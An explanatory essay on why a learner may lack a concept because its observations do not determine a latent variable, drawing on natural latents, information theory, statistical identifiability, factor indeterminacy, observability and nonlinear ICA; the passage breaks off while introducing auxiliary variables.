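# When a learner lacks a concept because its observations do not determine the variable, not because the variable is unnatural

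## What are the possible reasons a learner lacks a concept?

A learner is anything that builds a model of its surroundings from its senses or data, such as a person, an animal, or a neural network. Two learners in the same surroundings can form different concepts, and one may lack a concept that the other relies on. This may be because the concept is unnatural, a way of dividing up the world that is peculiar to the learner that uses it. Or the first learner's observations may not have determined the value of the variable that the concept describes, which is a limit of its senses. Two bodies of theory bear on this distinction: identifiability theory, which concerns what data can determine, and the theory of natural latents, which concerns the variables that different minds should share.

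*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses the temperature of a gas at equilibrium as a standard example of a concept that very different observers should arrive at. Measuring any one moderately large chunk of the gas gives the temperature of all the others, and given the temperature, the molecular details of one chunk provide no information about the details of another. Suppose the gas is in a sealed, painted container, and a learner has only a camera that records the container's colour. The paint is the same blue at 280 kelvin as at 320, so the learner cannot determine the temperature however long it watches. Its failure is not evidence against temperature as a concept.

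A *variable* is any quantity that takes one value in each state of the world, such as the temperature of the gas, which might be 300 kelvin. A *latent variable* is a variable in a model that the learner has to infer because it does not observe it, such as a coin's bias, estimated at 0.7 from 1,000 flips. A *sensor map* is the function from states of the world to what the learner receives. One simple example in LaValle's *11.1.1 Sensors* (2020) is the odd/even sensor, which takes a whole number and returns 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, so 6 and 8 give the same reading. Grouping states by their reading partitions the space of states, and this partition is in effect the sensor's resolution. *Virtual Reality for Robots* (2019) applies the same idea to a proximity sensor that reports only whether a wall is within five centimetres, so a robot with only that sensor cannot distinguish one centimetre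 from four. The camera pointed at the painted container is what LaValle calls a null sensor. It returns the same reading at every temperature, so its partition has a single cell.

### Measuring what an observation leaves open

Many sensors only partly determine a variable, and we can use information theory to measure how much. The *entropy* of a variable Z, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), is the uncertainty about Z in bits. It is 1 bit for a fair coin, 0 for a coin with two heads, and about 0.47 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten.

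Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, uses a noisy telephone line, on which Alice sends X and Bob hears Y, to introduce two further quantities. The *conditional entropy* H(X|Y) is Bob's average remaining uncertainty about X after he hears Y. It equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), the entropy of the pair minus the entropy of what he heard. If Alice sends fair bits and the line flips one in ten at random, this is about 1.47 − 1 = 0.47 bits. The *mutual information* I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is the information about X that Bob gains from hearing Y, here about 0.53 bits. If the line flips half of the bits, the conditional entropy rises to 1 bit and the mutual information falls to zero, even though every bit that Alice sends still goes into what Bob hears.

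Let S stand for everything a given learner receives. S *determines* a variable Z when, given the correct model of how the world produces S, H(Z|S) is zero or close to it. (Whether the learner could find the correct model from the data alone is a separate question, called identifiability.) The definition allows values close to zero because real cases seldom reach it. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and computes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Someone who sees only one batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the median of the other, compared with about 1 bit for someone who sees neither, so for most purposes one batch determines the other's median. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are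 nearly fair.

### Undetermined, unnatural or unlearned

A learner may show no sign of having a variable Z because its observations do not determine Z, as the camera's did not determine temperature. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore treat every limited observation of a physical system as a many-to-one function of the exact state of all its particles. On that view, every realistic observer misses a great deal. More memory or longer training does not help, because states that differ in Z produce the same observations.

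Alternatively, S may determine Z, but the learner is right to ignore Z because it is a poor summary of the world. Shalizi and Moore give the example of nematic liquid crystals, in which rod-shaped molecules line up along a local direction called the director. The rods are the same at both ends, so an arrow pointing up and an arrow pointing down describe the same arrangement. An experimenter who did not know this might record the director as an ordinary arrow. Each record would then have a definite head and tail, but which end was the head would be pure chance. A learner that merged opposite arrows would lose no predictive power, so merging them would not be a mistake.

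There are very many such variables. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, Shalizi and Moore put the entropy of the internal energy at 33.3 bits and that of the exact microscopic state at 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. An observer with perfect eyesight could determine the entire microscopic state, but would have little reason to form concepts for more than a tiny fraction of it.

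The remaining possibility is that the learner missed Z even though Z was natural and the observations determined it. Its training objective may not have rewarded learning Z, its capacity may have been too small, or its training may have been too short or badly chosen. Or the learner may have Z, but the researcher's *probe*, a test for the variable in a trained model, failed to find it.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe a model that may lack the concept of gravitational force. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets, which it did accurately. They then tested whether the model extrapolates as if it relied on the quantities used in Newtonian mechanics, and found little tendency to do so. When they trained it further to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a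 nonsensical law of gravitation. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), gravitational force failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens (units of training data), for reasons that remained unclear. That paper focuses on explaining the failure and looks to inductive biases, the tendencies that a model brings to data.

Closely spaced observations of a planet's position determine its acceleration. The force on the planet is its mass times that acceleration, but a light planet follows practically the same orbit whatever its mass, so the orbit alone does not determine the size of the force. It does determine the force's direction and how the force weakens as the planet moves away from its star. Missing information could therefore explain an error of scale, but it is hard to see how it could explain a nonsensical law.

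### A world of two regions

Whether a learner's observations determine a variable is independent of whether the variable is a good summary. A world of three coin flips is enough to show this.

Let L, N1 and N2 be independent fair bits, and suppose the world has two regions, X1 = (L, N1) and X2 = (L, N2). We judge whether a variable is natural relative to these regions, which we call the *reference observables*. A particular learner may observe something different. For example, the regions could be two chunks of the gas, where L is 1 if the whole container is hot and 0 if it is cold, N1 records some molecular detail of the first chunk, and N2 records some molecular detail of the second.

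Each region has 2 bits of entropy and the two together have 3, so their mutual information is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit, which is L. Predicting X2 from X1 requires L but not N1. In this informal sense, L is natural because both regions share it, and N1 is not, regardless of what anyone can perceive. The formal definition sets exact conditions over stated observables.

Three learners each have a one-bit sensor. Sensor A reads L, sensor B reads N1, and sensor C reads L XOR N1, which is 0 when the two bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

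| Sensor | Reading | Uncertainty left about L | Uncertainty left about N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | L | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| B | N1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| C | L XOR N1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

All four combinations of natural or unnatural with determined or undetermined occur:

| | Determined | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | L under sensor A | L under sensor B or C |
| Unnatural | N1 under sensor B | N1 under sensor A |

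If the learner with sensor A has no concept of L, the fault lies with its training, its capacity or the probe, because L is natural and the learner's observations determine it. The learner with sensor B cannot determine L from its observations, like the camera with the painted container. It may well form a concept of N1, since it has nothing else to work with, but that concept will be useless outside the first region. The learner with sensor A has two sufficient reasons to lack N1, because its observations do not determine N1 and because N1 is unnatural. Someone diagnosing it from the outside who knows only that it lacks N1 has no grounds to favour either reason.

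### Being affected by a variable without carrying information about it

Sensor C gives the learner no information about L, although an engineer testing it could easily conclude that it detects L, because flipping L with N1 held fixed always flips the reading. A reading of 0 occurs both when L and N1 are 0 and when they are both 1, and these cases are equally likely. A reading of 1 is just as ambiguous. H(L|C) is therefore 1 bit, the same as before the learner observed C, and I(L;C) is zero. The state with both bits at 0 and the state with both at 1 form an *indistinguishable pair*: they differ in L but give the learner the same observation. Cryptographers use this arrangement in the one-time pad, where a sender combines each bit of a message with a random key bit. Every message bit affects the ciphertext, but an eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the message.

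In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) use the same relation to argue against two familiar measures of causal strength. The average causal effect compares how often the output is 1 when an experimenter sets the input to 1 and when she sets it to 0. In the XOR case the output is 1 half the time under both settings, so the measured effect is zero. The second measure, the share of the output's variance that the input accounts for, is also zero. Both measures average over the other input, so they miss an influence that shows only when that input is held fixed. Janzing and colleagues therefore require causal strength to be at least the mutual information between cause and effect given the effect's other causes. For sensor C that quantity, I(L;C|N1), is 1 bit, the most a one-bit sensor allows, even though the reading alone carries no information about L.

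The reading and N1 together determine L, although neither does so alone. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats XOR as the canonical case of synergy, in which each input alone gives 0 bits about the output and both together give the full 1 bit. Each of L, N1 and the reading is the XOR of the other two, so any two of them determine the third.

Sensor C carries zero bits about L only if N1 is exactly fair, but a small departure from fairness adds very little information. If N1 had a 45% chance of being 1, sensor C would carry less than 0.01 bits about L. If the chance were 10%, sensor C would be equivalent to Alice's telephone line and would carry about 0.53 bits. LaValle similarly notes that an odd/even sensor subject to interference is useless if nothing is known about how the interference behaves, but may be informative if the interference's probabilities are known.

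Repeating the observation does not help the learner either if N1 is a fresh fair bit each time. The readings are then fair coin flips whatever L is, so even a million of them give no information about L. If N1 instead stays fixed while L varies, a learner that knows this can tell from a change in the reading that L has changed, but not which value L has.

### When disagreement counts against a concept

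This matters because researchers use agreement between learners as evidence about concepts. Wentworth and Lorell cite how quickly babies learn words, the human-interpretable structure in neural networks and the success of merging separately trained networks, and infer that different minds largely converge on the same concepts. A failure to converge is evidence against a concept only if the learners could have detected the variable. The learner with sensor B could not detect L, so its lack of the concept has no bearing on whether L is natural. It also doesn't contradict Wentworth and Lorell's theorems, which concern agents that already make the same predictions about both regions.

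Shalizi and Moore draw a similar distinction in physics. The macroscopic states an observer arrives at depend on what the observer can measure, which they call subjective, and on the system's dynamics, which are objective. Two observers with different instruments may describe the same gas differently without either being wrong.

Confusion on this point has already affected measurements of neural networks. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024) holds that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, converge toward one representation of reality as they grow. Much of the evidence comes from a score that checks whether items that are close neighbours in one network are also close in the other. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that this score conflates genuine misalignment with the many-to-many structure of real image-text data. A caption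 such as "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs and does not specify the dog's breed. A network given only the caption cannot place the item as precisely as one given the photograph, which lowers the score even if neither network is biased against the concept of breed.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models may converge toward a shared statistical model of the structure that generates their observations. This reading is easier to defend, but it means we can conclude less from a failure to converge when two models receive different observations.

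Learners can also agree on a concept because they have the same sensors, not because the variable is natural. Two learners that both have sensor B will agree perfectly about N1, a variable private to one region, and neither will have a concept of L.

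## When do observations determine a latent variable?

Whether S determines Z is a question about a single observation, given the correct model. Statisticians more often ask whether unlimited observations would be enough to find the model itself. Both are called questions of identifiability, but they can have different answers. After testing a million patients, a doctor may know how often a test gives false results and still be unsure whether a particular patient is ill.

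### Can unlimited data fix the model?

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divides inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to their joint distribution, and the second goes from that distribution to the equations that generate it. More observations of the same kind help only with the first step, so they add nothing once the learner knows the distribution.

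The standard definitions come from *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950). A *structure* consists of a probability distribution over the latent variables and a rule that computes the observations from them, with every number specified. (This is what "the correct model" means in the definition of determined.) Each structure generates exactly one distribution of observations, and two structures are *observationally equivalent* if they generate the same distribution. A feature of the true structure is *identifiable* if it has the same value in every equivalent structure that the investigator is willing to consider. If θ is the whole structure and P_θ is the distribution it generates, θ is identifiable when P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′. *A general theory of identification* (2020) states the same condition as a requirement that the map from θ to P_θ be injective.

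Researchers who studied accidents found that the number of accidents per person roughly followed a negative binomial distribution. This distribution results if each person has accidents at a constant rate and the rates vary between people in a certain way, so the researchers inferred a latent variable, accident proneness. *Statistical Identifiability* traces the inference to the false assumption that only a mixture of this kind can produce a negative binomial. The same distribution also arises if everyone starts out equal and each accident raises the chance of another. The counts alone therefore do not determine whether some people are more accident-prone to begin with.

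Some features of a structure can be identifiable while others are not. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) illustrates this with a market in which each observed price and quantity is the point where a supply curve crosses a demand curve. If changes in consumers' incomes shift only demand, the crossing points trace out the supply curve. The data then determine the slope of supply but provide no information about the slope of demand. In 1915 the economist Philip Wright recognised that an apparently upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand.

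Identifiability also depends on what the investigator assumes. Koopmans and Reiersol consider two quantities related by a straight line with slope β, each measured with a normally distributed error. If the true values are also normal, the two measurements have a joint normal distribution. Two means, two variances and a covariance describe it completely, and any slope is compatible with those five numbers. If the true values have a skewed distribution instead, the measurements determine β. Let a and b be the two measurements minus their means. Normal errors contribute nothing to the average of a³ or of a²b, so β equals the average of a²b divided by the average of a³.

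An investigator can check which case applies, because the measurements are normal in only one of them. Such a check is not always possible, and Koopmans and Reiersol warn against choosing assumptions just because they make an interesting feature identifiable. They think assumptions should come from prior knowledge of the phenomenon and perhaps from considerations of simplicity.

### What one observation reveals under the correct model

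Determining the value of a latent variable on a particular occasion is a separate matter that requires H(Z|S) = 0 under the true structure. Equivalently, Z = g(S) with probability 1 for some function g.

A learner can know the structure without being able to determine the latent variable's value on a particular occasion. Suppose that three sensors read the same fair bit. Each is wrong with the same unknown probability e, which is below one half, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree with probability e² + (1 − e)². A learner that observes them agreeing 82% of the time can work out that e is 0.1, and it then knows the whole structure. But if the three readings on one occasion are 1, 1 and 0, the probability that the bit is 0 is still 10%, however many earlier bits the learner has observed.

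### Factor analysis: known loadings and unknown scores

Factor analysis is the classic case of this kind. Psychologists developed it to study intelligence tests. In the simplest version, a pupil takes several tests, and her standardised score on test j is

x_j = λ_j ξ + ε_j

Here ξ is a common factor, such as the general intelligence that Charles Spearman called g. The *loading* λ_j measures how strongly test j depends on the factor, and the unique part ε_j covers everything else that affects it. The factor has variance 1, and the factor and the unique parts are all independent of one another.

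The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. Suppose tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.56, tests 1 and 3 at 0.48, and tests 2 and 3 at 0.42. Then λ₁² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the first loading is 0.8, and the same method gives 0.7 and 0.6 for the others. Reversing the signs of all three loadings would fit equally well, but this only reverses the direction in which the factor is measured. With several factors, more solutions fit equally well, and Koopmans and Reiersol show that the investigator needs additional assumptions, for instance that each factor is absent from enough of the tests.

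A pupil's *factor score* is her own value of ξ. The best prediction of it from her test scores is a weighted sum, ξ̂, which accounts for a share R² of the factor's variance:

R² = A / (1 + A), where A is the sum of λ_j² / (1 − λ_j²) over the tests.

For the three tests above, R² is about 0.77. R² is more convenient here than conditional entropy because the factor is continuous, and specifying its exact value would take infinitely many bits. Peeters (2026) stresses in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* that the shortfall from 1 does not depend on sample size. Testing a million pupils would give very accurate estimates of the loadings, but each pupil's factor would still have to be estimated from only three scores.

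In 1955 Louis Guttman showed how serious this can be. His construction starts with the predicted score ξ̂ and any random variable s that is independent of all the test scores and has mean 0 and variance 1. A random number generator could supply it. Two new factors are then

ξ′ = ξ̂ + √(1 − R²) s  and  ξ″ = ξ̂ − √(1 − R²) s

Both have variance 1 and the correlation with each test that the loadings require, and what they leave unexplained in the tests has all the properties of the unique parts, so they are equally valid versions of the factor. The predictable part contributes R² to their correlation and the arbitrary part subtracts 1 − R², so they correlate at 2R² − 1. Guttman showed that no two valid versions correlate lower than this. The minimum is about 0.53 for the three tests, and it would be zero if R² were 0.5. A pupil with a predicted score of 0.5 and an s of 1 would then score about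 1.2 on one version and −0.2 on the other.

Infinitely many sets of factor scores fit any common factor model equally well, but Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, argues that many researchers do not know this because few textbooks mention it. Those who do know have disagreed about what it means. According to Peeters's history of the debate, David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that the factor is simply a random variable whose value remains uncertain once the test scores are known, and that psychologists should report this uncertainty. In 1996 Michael Maraun sided instead with those who emphasise that many different factors can be constructed to fit the model. Peeters agrees that researchers should quantify the uncertainty but denies that this solves the problem, because the predicted scores still lack properties that the factor has in the model, such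 as a variance of 1 (theirs is R²).

Much of this dispute is about whether there is one true factor with unknown values. Both sides accept that the test scores leave a share 1 − R² of the factor's variance unexplained, and that is enough to make the factor undetermined.

The reply that does remove the indeterminacy is to add more tests. If p tests all have the same loading λ, the formula becomes R² = pλ² / (1 + (p − 1)λ²). With loadings of 0.5 it gives the following values:

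| Number of tests | R² | Lowest correlation between two valid versions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 297 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

*How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) treats an R² of 0.5 as the minimum for usable factor scores and 0.8 or 0.9 as a more reasonable standard. Three tests with loadings of 0.5 are far too few to meet the higher standard.

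H. T. H. Piaggio showed in the 1930s that the indeterminate part of g vanishes as the number of tests grows to infinity. Peeters generalises this result to several correlated factors, provided that the number of tests bearing on each factor grows in proportion to the total and that their loadings, relative to the noise, do not shrink towards zero. All valid versions of a factor then converge on the predicted score. Peeters calls an infinite number of tests necessary as well as sufficient, but this assumes that every test has some unique part. *Conditions for factor (in)determinacy in factor analysis* (Krijnen, Dijkstra and Gill, 1998) gives conditions under which a finite number is enough. With a single factor, one test with no unique part would be enough, because its score would be the factor.

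The main practical difficulty is that the extra tests must measure the same factors as the old ones, and a psychologist would struggle to write 297 different tests of one ability. Peeters accepts that the model may be unsuited to traditional behavioural surveys and recommends it for data with hundreds or thousands of measured features.

Peeters also connects factor indeterminacy to *posterior collapse*, a problem in variational autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn latent variables and generate data from them. In posterior collapse, receiving an item does not change the network's probability distribution over a latent variable. Researchers have often blamed the training objective or the optimisation, which would mean that the network failed to learn a variable that its data determine. Peeters argues that the data do not determine the variable, and that the risk rises with each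 additional layer of latent variables because each layer has fewer variables below it to indicate its values. For deep networks, this argument rests on a thought experiment that extends the linear case. It does not rule out that a network sometimes ignores a latent variable that its data would determine.

### Orbits and the mass of the Sun

Conversely, an observation can determine the variable even when no amount of data identifies the model. Suppose that in sensor C, which reads L XOR N1, N1 is permanently stuck at one value. A learner with the correct model, which specifies that value, can work out L from every reading. But the readings are fair coin flips whether N1 is stuck at 0 or 1, so the learner can't tell from them which model is correct and can identify L only up to swapping its two values. This failure is mild because the learner still has a variable that tracks L perfectly, but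 nonlinear mixing of latent variables can leave much less orderly ambiguities.

A real example is the Sun's mass, which the planets' orbits alone do not determine. A light body at distance r from the Sun accelerates towards it at GM/r², where M is the Sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. Doubling M and halving G leaves every orbit unchanged, so the orbits determine only the product GM. The length of a year and the Earth's distance from the Sun give GM as about 1.327 × 10²⁰ m³/s², and the other planets' orbits give the same value. This is still true if the planets are heavy enough to affect the Sun and each other, because multiplying every mass by the same factor and dividing G by that factor leaves the orbits unchanged.

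Separating the two required measuring the attraction between objects of known mass. Henry Cavendish did this in 1798 with lead balls and a torsion balance, although he expressed the result as the density of the Earth and later physicists restated it as a value of G. The Sun's GM is still known far more precisely than G. The International Astronomical Union's 2009 system of constants gives GM with a relative uncertainty of less than one part in ten billion. CODATA, which publishes recommended values of the physical constants, gives G as 6.67430 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻² with a relative uncertainty of 22 parts per million, roughly 300,000 times larger. Because of the uncertainty in G, the Sun's mass in kilograms is uncertain by about seven times the mass of the Earth.

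A learner that knows G can determine a star's mass from the orbit of a single planet. A learner trained only on orbits could correctly represent the relative masses of a thousand stars and have no way to find G. If it lacked the concept of G as a separate quantity, this would not be a defect in its training.

### Identical readings, constant variables and inseparable ones

Apart from noise, observations commonly fail to determine a variable in one of three ways. In the simplest case, the sensor gives the same reading for different values of the variable. The Sun is about 400 times as wide as the Moon and about 400 times as far away, so each looks about half a degree across. A photograph records angles, and a small nearby object can span the same angle as a large distant one. Without other clues, the photograph does not determine an object's size, and more photographs from the same spot would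 not help.

Observations may also fail to determine a variable because it has the same value throughout the data. The period of a pendulum depends on its length and the strength of gravity, but a clockmaker who only ever worked in Paris would have seen only the length vary. In 1672 the astronomer Jean Richer took a pendulum clock to Cayenne, near the equator, and found that it lost about two and a half minutes a day because gravity is slightly weaker there. The data from Paris gave no reason to treat gravity as a variable.

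Alternatively, a variable may change but always together with another one. In a survey from a single year, a person's year of birth gives their age to within a year. Suppose trust in banks changes by b points with each year of age and by c points with each later year of birth. Someone a year older was also born a year earlier, so the survey determines only the difference b − c. It cannot distinguish an effect of ageing from an effect of growing up in a particular period. Lewbel lists this problem, perfect collinearity, among the common reasons why parameters are not identifiable. A second survey ten years later would observe people born in the same year at two different ages, but the date of the survey might then also affect trust, and any two of the three variables determine the third.

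Conditional entropy can be misleading when a variable is constant or inseparable from another. The strength of gravity is constant in the Paris data, so it has zero entropy and, on a literal reading, S determines it. In the single survey, a respondent's age almost determines her year of birth. The uncertainty appears only when the calculation includes situations missing from the data, such as clocks in Cayenne or surveys from other years. A claim that S determines Z therefore needs a stated range of situations. Lewbel similarly notes that even unlimited experimental data show how an outcome depends on temperature only over the range in which someone can run the experiment, which does not extend to a million degrees.

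### What a velocity sensor never reveals

A learner can combine readings taken over time, and control theory specifies when these are enough to determine a system's state. Control engineers call a system *observable* if its equations of motion and the sensor's output over some period together determine its initial state. Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept in 1960.

A cart rolls along a straight track at constant speed. Its state is its position and velocity. If the sensor measures position, two readings are enough to work out the velocity, so the system is observable. If the sensor measures only velocity, the system is not observable. A cart that starts at 0 metres and one that starts at 100 metres with the same velocity are an indistinguishable pair, because they give the same reading at every moment.

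Linear systems have a simple test for observability. The state is a vector z of n numbers that changes at the rate Az, and the sensor reads Cz, where A and C are matrices. The reading's rate of change is then CAz, the rate of change of that is CA²z, and so on. The system is observable exactly when the rows of C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ together have rank n, meaning they contain n independent pieces of information about the state. For the cart with a position sensor, C is (1, 0) and CA is (0, 1), so the rank is 2. With a velocity sensor, C is (0, 1) and CA is (0, 0), so the rank is only 1.

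Whether observations determine a latent variable depends on the dynamics as well as the sensor. If a spring of known stiffness ties the cart to a wall, the spring's pull depends on the cart's position. The velocity sensor then reveals the position, because the cart's acceleration shows how far the spring has stretched.

Observability assumes that the equations of motion are known. *On Structural Identifiability* (1970) introduced a separate concept, structural identifiability, which concerns whether measurements of a system's inputs and outputs can reveal its internal couplings, and which experiments this would require. The paper concentrates on compartmental models, such as those of a drug moving between blood and tissue. Engineers therefore use "observability" for recovering the state and "identifiability" for recovering the model, while statisticians often use one word for both.

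### Partial determination and the cost of missing information

One reading of a fair bit with a 10% error rate leaves about 0.469 bits of uncertainty, as on Alice's telephone line. The three independent readings from the earlier example leave about 0.138 bits on average. They all agree 73% of the time, which leaves only 0.015 bits. The other 27% of the time they split two to one, which leaves 0.469 bits, the same as a single reading.

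With enough such readings, the uncertainty approaches zero, so this kind of noise is the least serious obstacle to determining the variable. But this depends on the errors being independent. If all the readings come through the same faulty component and are always wrong together, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain whether there are three readings or a thousand.

Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, converts uncertainty in bits into a minimum rate of error. Suppose Z has K possible values and someone guesses it from S by any method at all, with a probability P of being wrong. Then

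H(Z|S) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(K − 1)

where h(P) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P. For a bit, K − 1 is 1 and the last term disappears, so h(P) must be at least H(Z|S). With one noisy reading this requires an error rate of at least 10%, which is exactly what trusting the reading achieves. With three readings the bound is about 1.9%. The best method, a majority vote, is wrong 2.8% of the time, so the inequality gives a floor that may not be attainable.

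When Z has more possible values, missing information can lead to more errors. If Z has 16 possible values and S leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about it, every method of guessing Z from S is wrong at least 51% of the time. If S always leaves eight equally likely values, which is also 3 bits of uncertainty, the best guess is wrong 87.5% of the time. These limits apply to a neural network of any size after any amount of training, because they depend only on S and Z.

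The inequality also gives an upper limit on H(Z|S) from a guesser's measured error rate. If a network predicts a binary variable from S with 97% accuracy, at most 0.19 bits of uncertainty remain, so S nearly determines the variable. Poor accuracy is much less informative. At 60% accuracy, the limit is 0.97 bits, so S could still determine the variable completely and the network could have failed to learn how.

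## Does failing to identify a latent variable mean that information about it is missing?

No, observations can determine a latent variable without identifying the model, as with the stuck sensor. In that example, only which value of L to call 1 was in doubt, but far more can be in doubt when several latent variables are mixed together. Most of the theory about this comes from *independent component analysis* (ICA), a family of methods for recovering independent latent variables from observed mixtures of them.

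Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a different weighted sum of their voices. If the voices are independent and not normally distributed, ICA can separate them without knowing the weights. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that this is possible because non-normal data contain information beyond their variances and covariances. Skewed values revealed the slope in Koopmans and Reiersol's example for the same reason. ICA can't determine the order or scale of the voices, but this rarely matters.

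*Nonlinear* ICA replaces the weighted sums with x = f(z), where z is the list of latent variables and f can be any smooth invertible function. Because f is invertible, no two values of z give the same observation. Anyone who knew f could invert it to recover every latent variable exactly, but the difficulty is in finding f.

### Rotating two normal variables

A graphics program draws discs whose size z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent and normally distributed, each measured in standard deviations from its average. If we plot size against brightness for many discs, we get a round cloud, because the probability density depends only on z₁² + z₂². Rotating the cloud leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

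w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

These are also independent and normal with variance 1. The first is high for large, bright discs and the second for small, bright ones.

Let U be the rotation, so that w = Uz. The original program draws the disc f(z). A second program could start from w, rotate it back and then apply f. It would draw the same disc, because f(U⁻¹w) = f(U⁻¹Uz) = f(z), so the two programs produce the same distribution of images. A learner that receives only the images cannot tell whether the latent variables are size and brightness or w₁ and w₂. Every other angle of rotation gives another candidate pair.

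None of this removes any information. A disc of average brightness that is one standard deviation larger than average has w₁ = 0.71 and w₂ = −0.71, and the two coordinates together recover its size exactly, as (w₁ − w₂)/√2 = 1. But w₁ alone accounts for only half of the variance in size, so a researcher who examined the coordinates one at a time could easily conclude that the learner had only rough information about size.

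*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses a rotation of this kind to illustrate why ordinary variational autoencoders are not identifiable. Training makes the network's distribution of images match the data, but this doesn't guarantee that its latent variables match the ones that generated the data.

The two-region example has a discrete version of the same problem. A learner could observe all of the first region, (L, N1), as one of four arbitrary, equally common symbols. There are 24 ways to label four symbols with two bits, and all of them produce two independent fair bits. In eight of them, the two bits are N1 and L XOR N1 (or their reverses), so neither is L or its reverse. With these labellings, each coordinate alone contains 0 bits of information about L, while the pair contains the full 1 bit.

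### Other distributions do not help

In the linear case, the rotation problem disappears if the latent variables are not normal. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that non-normality is not enough in the nonlinear case. If the mixing function can be anything, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they gave a way to construct families of them.

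The basic construction goes back to the statistician Georges Darmois in the early 1950s. Let x₁ be a person's height and x₂ their weight, which are strongly related. Define

u₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁)  and  u₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

The first number is the person's percentile for height, and the second is their percentile for weight among people of exactly the same height. Someone taller than 90% of people and heavier than 30% of people of that height gets (0.9, 0.3). The two numbers are independent, because at every height the weight percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1. They also determine the original measurements, since we can recover the height from the first number and then the weight from the second, so they meet every requirement for a pair of independent latent variables.

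We could also start with weight and use the percentile for height among people of the same weight, or start with body mass index. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* points out that practically any transformation of the data could be the first component, because the construction always supplies a second one independent of it, so requiring independence rules out almost nothing. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that assuming a single fixed distribution for the latent variables, whichever one we choose, is also insufficient for identifiability when observations are independent draws from one distribution.

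Linear ICA avoids this problem because weighted sums cannot carry out these percentile transformations. Restricting f is therefore one way to make the latent variables identifiable. According to Hyvärinen's publications page, the 1999 paper also proposed an identifiable version with a strongly restricted nonlinearity.

### The disentanglement experiments of 2018

In the 2010s, machine learning researchers tried to train networks without labels to produce *disentangled* representations, in which each coordinate tracks one factor behind the data, such as an object's size. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about both the models and the data. They showed that any two or more independent latent variables with continuous distributions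 can be transformed in infinitely many invertible ways that make every new variable depend on every old one but leave the joint distribution unchanged.

Their proof reduces the general case to the rotation. For two variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first step converts each value to the normal score with the same percentile, so the point (0.5, 0.84) becomes (0, 0.99). Rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.70, 0.70), and converting back to percentiles gives (0.76, 0.76). The new variables are still independent and evenly spread, whereas rotating the original square of values directly would have changed its shape. A method that receives only images cannot tell the scrambled variables from the originals, so its representation must entangle at least one of the two sets.

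The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real images and networks might have structure that favours the true factors. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They used six variants of the variational autoencoder, six strengths of regularisation (the extra penalty meant to encourage disentanglement), seven data sets of simple images and 50 random seeds for each combination. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement, which require knowing the true factors.

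The training objective accounted for only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Objective and regularisation strength together accounted for 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. No score that could be computed without labels reliably picked out the good models. When the settings that had scored best for one seed were tried with another seed on the same data set and measure, they matched or beat a randomly chosen model 81% of the time. This fell to 55% with a random data set and measure.

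We would expect results to depend this heavily on the seed if many representations fit equally well and chance determined which one the model learned. But the theorem does not explain all of the variation, since some runs may have trained badly.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested small networks and objectives from 2018 or earlier. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), added that measures of disentanglement do not always agree. Later theoretical work has focused on which extra assumptions are enough to identify the latent variables. For example, *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) removes the rotation ambiguity by assuming that the links between latent variables and observations are sparse. This resembles the older requirement in factor analysis that each factor be absent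 from enough of the tests.

### How an auxiliary variable helps

A learner can observe an additional variable instead of restricting f. Khemakhem and colleagues assume that each observation x comes with an auxiliary variable u, such as a time, a class label or a batch number. The latent variables must be independent given u, and their distributions must change with u while f stays the same.

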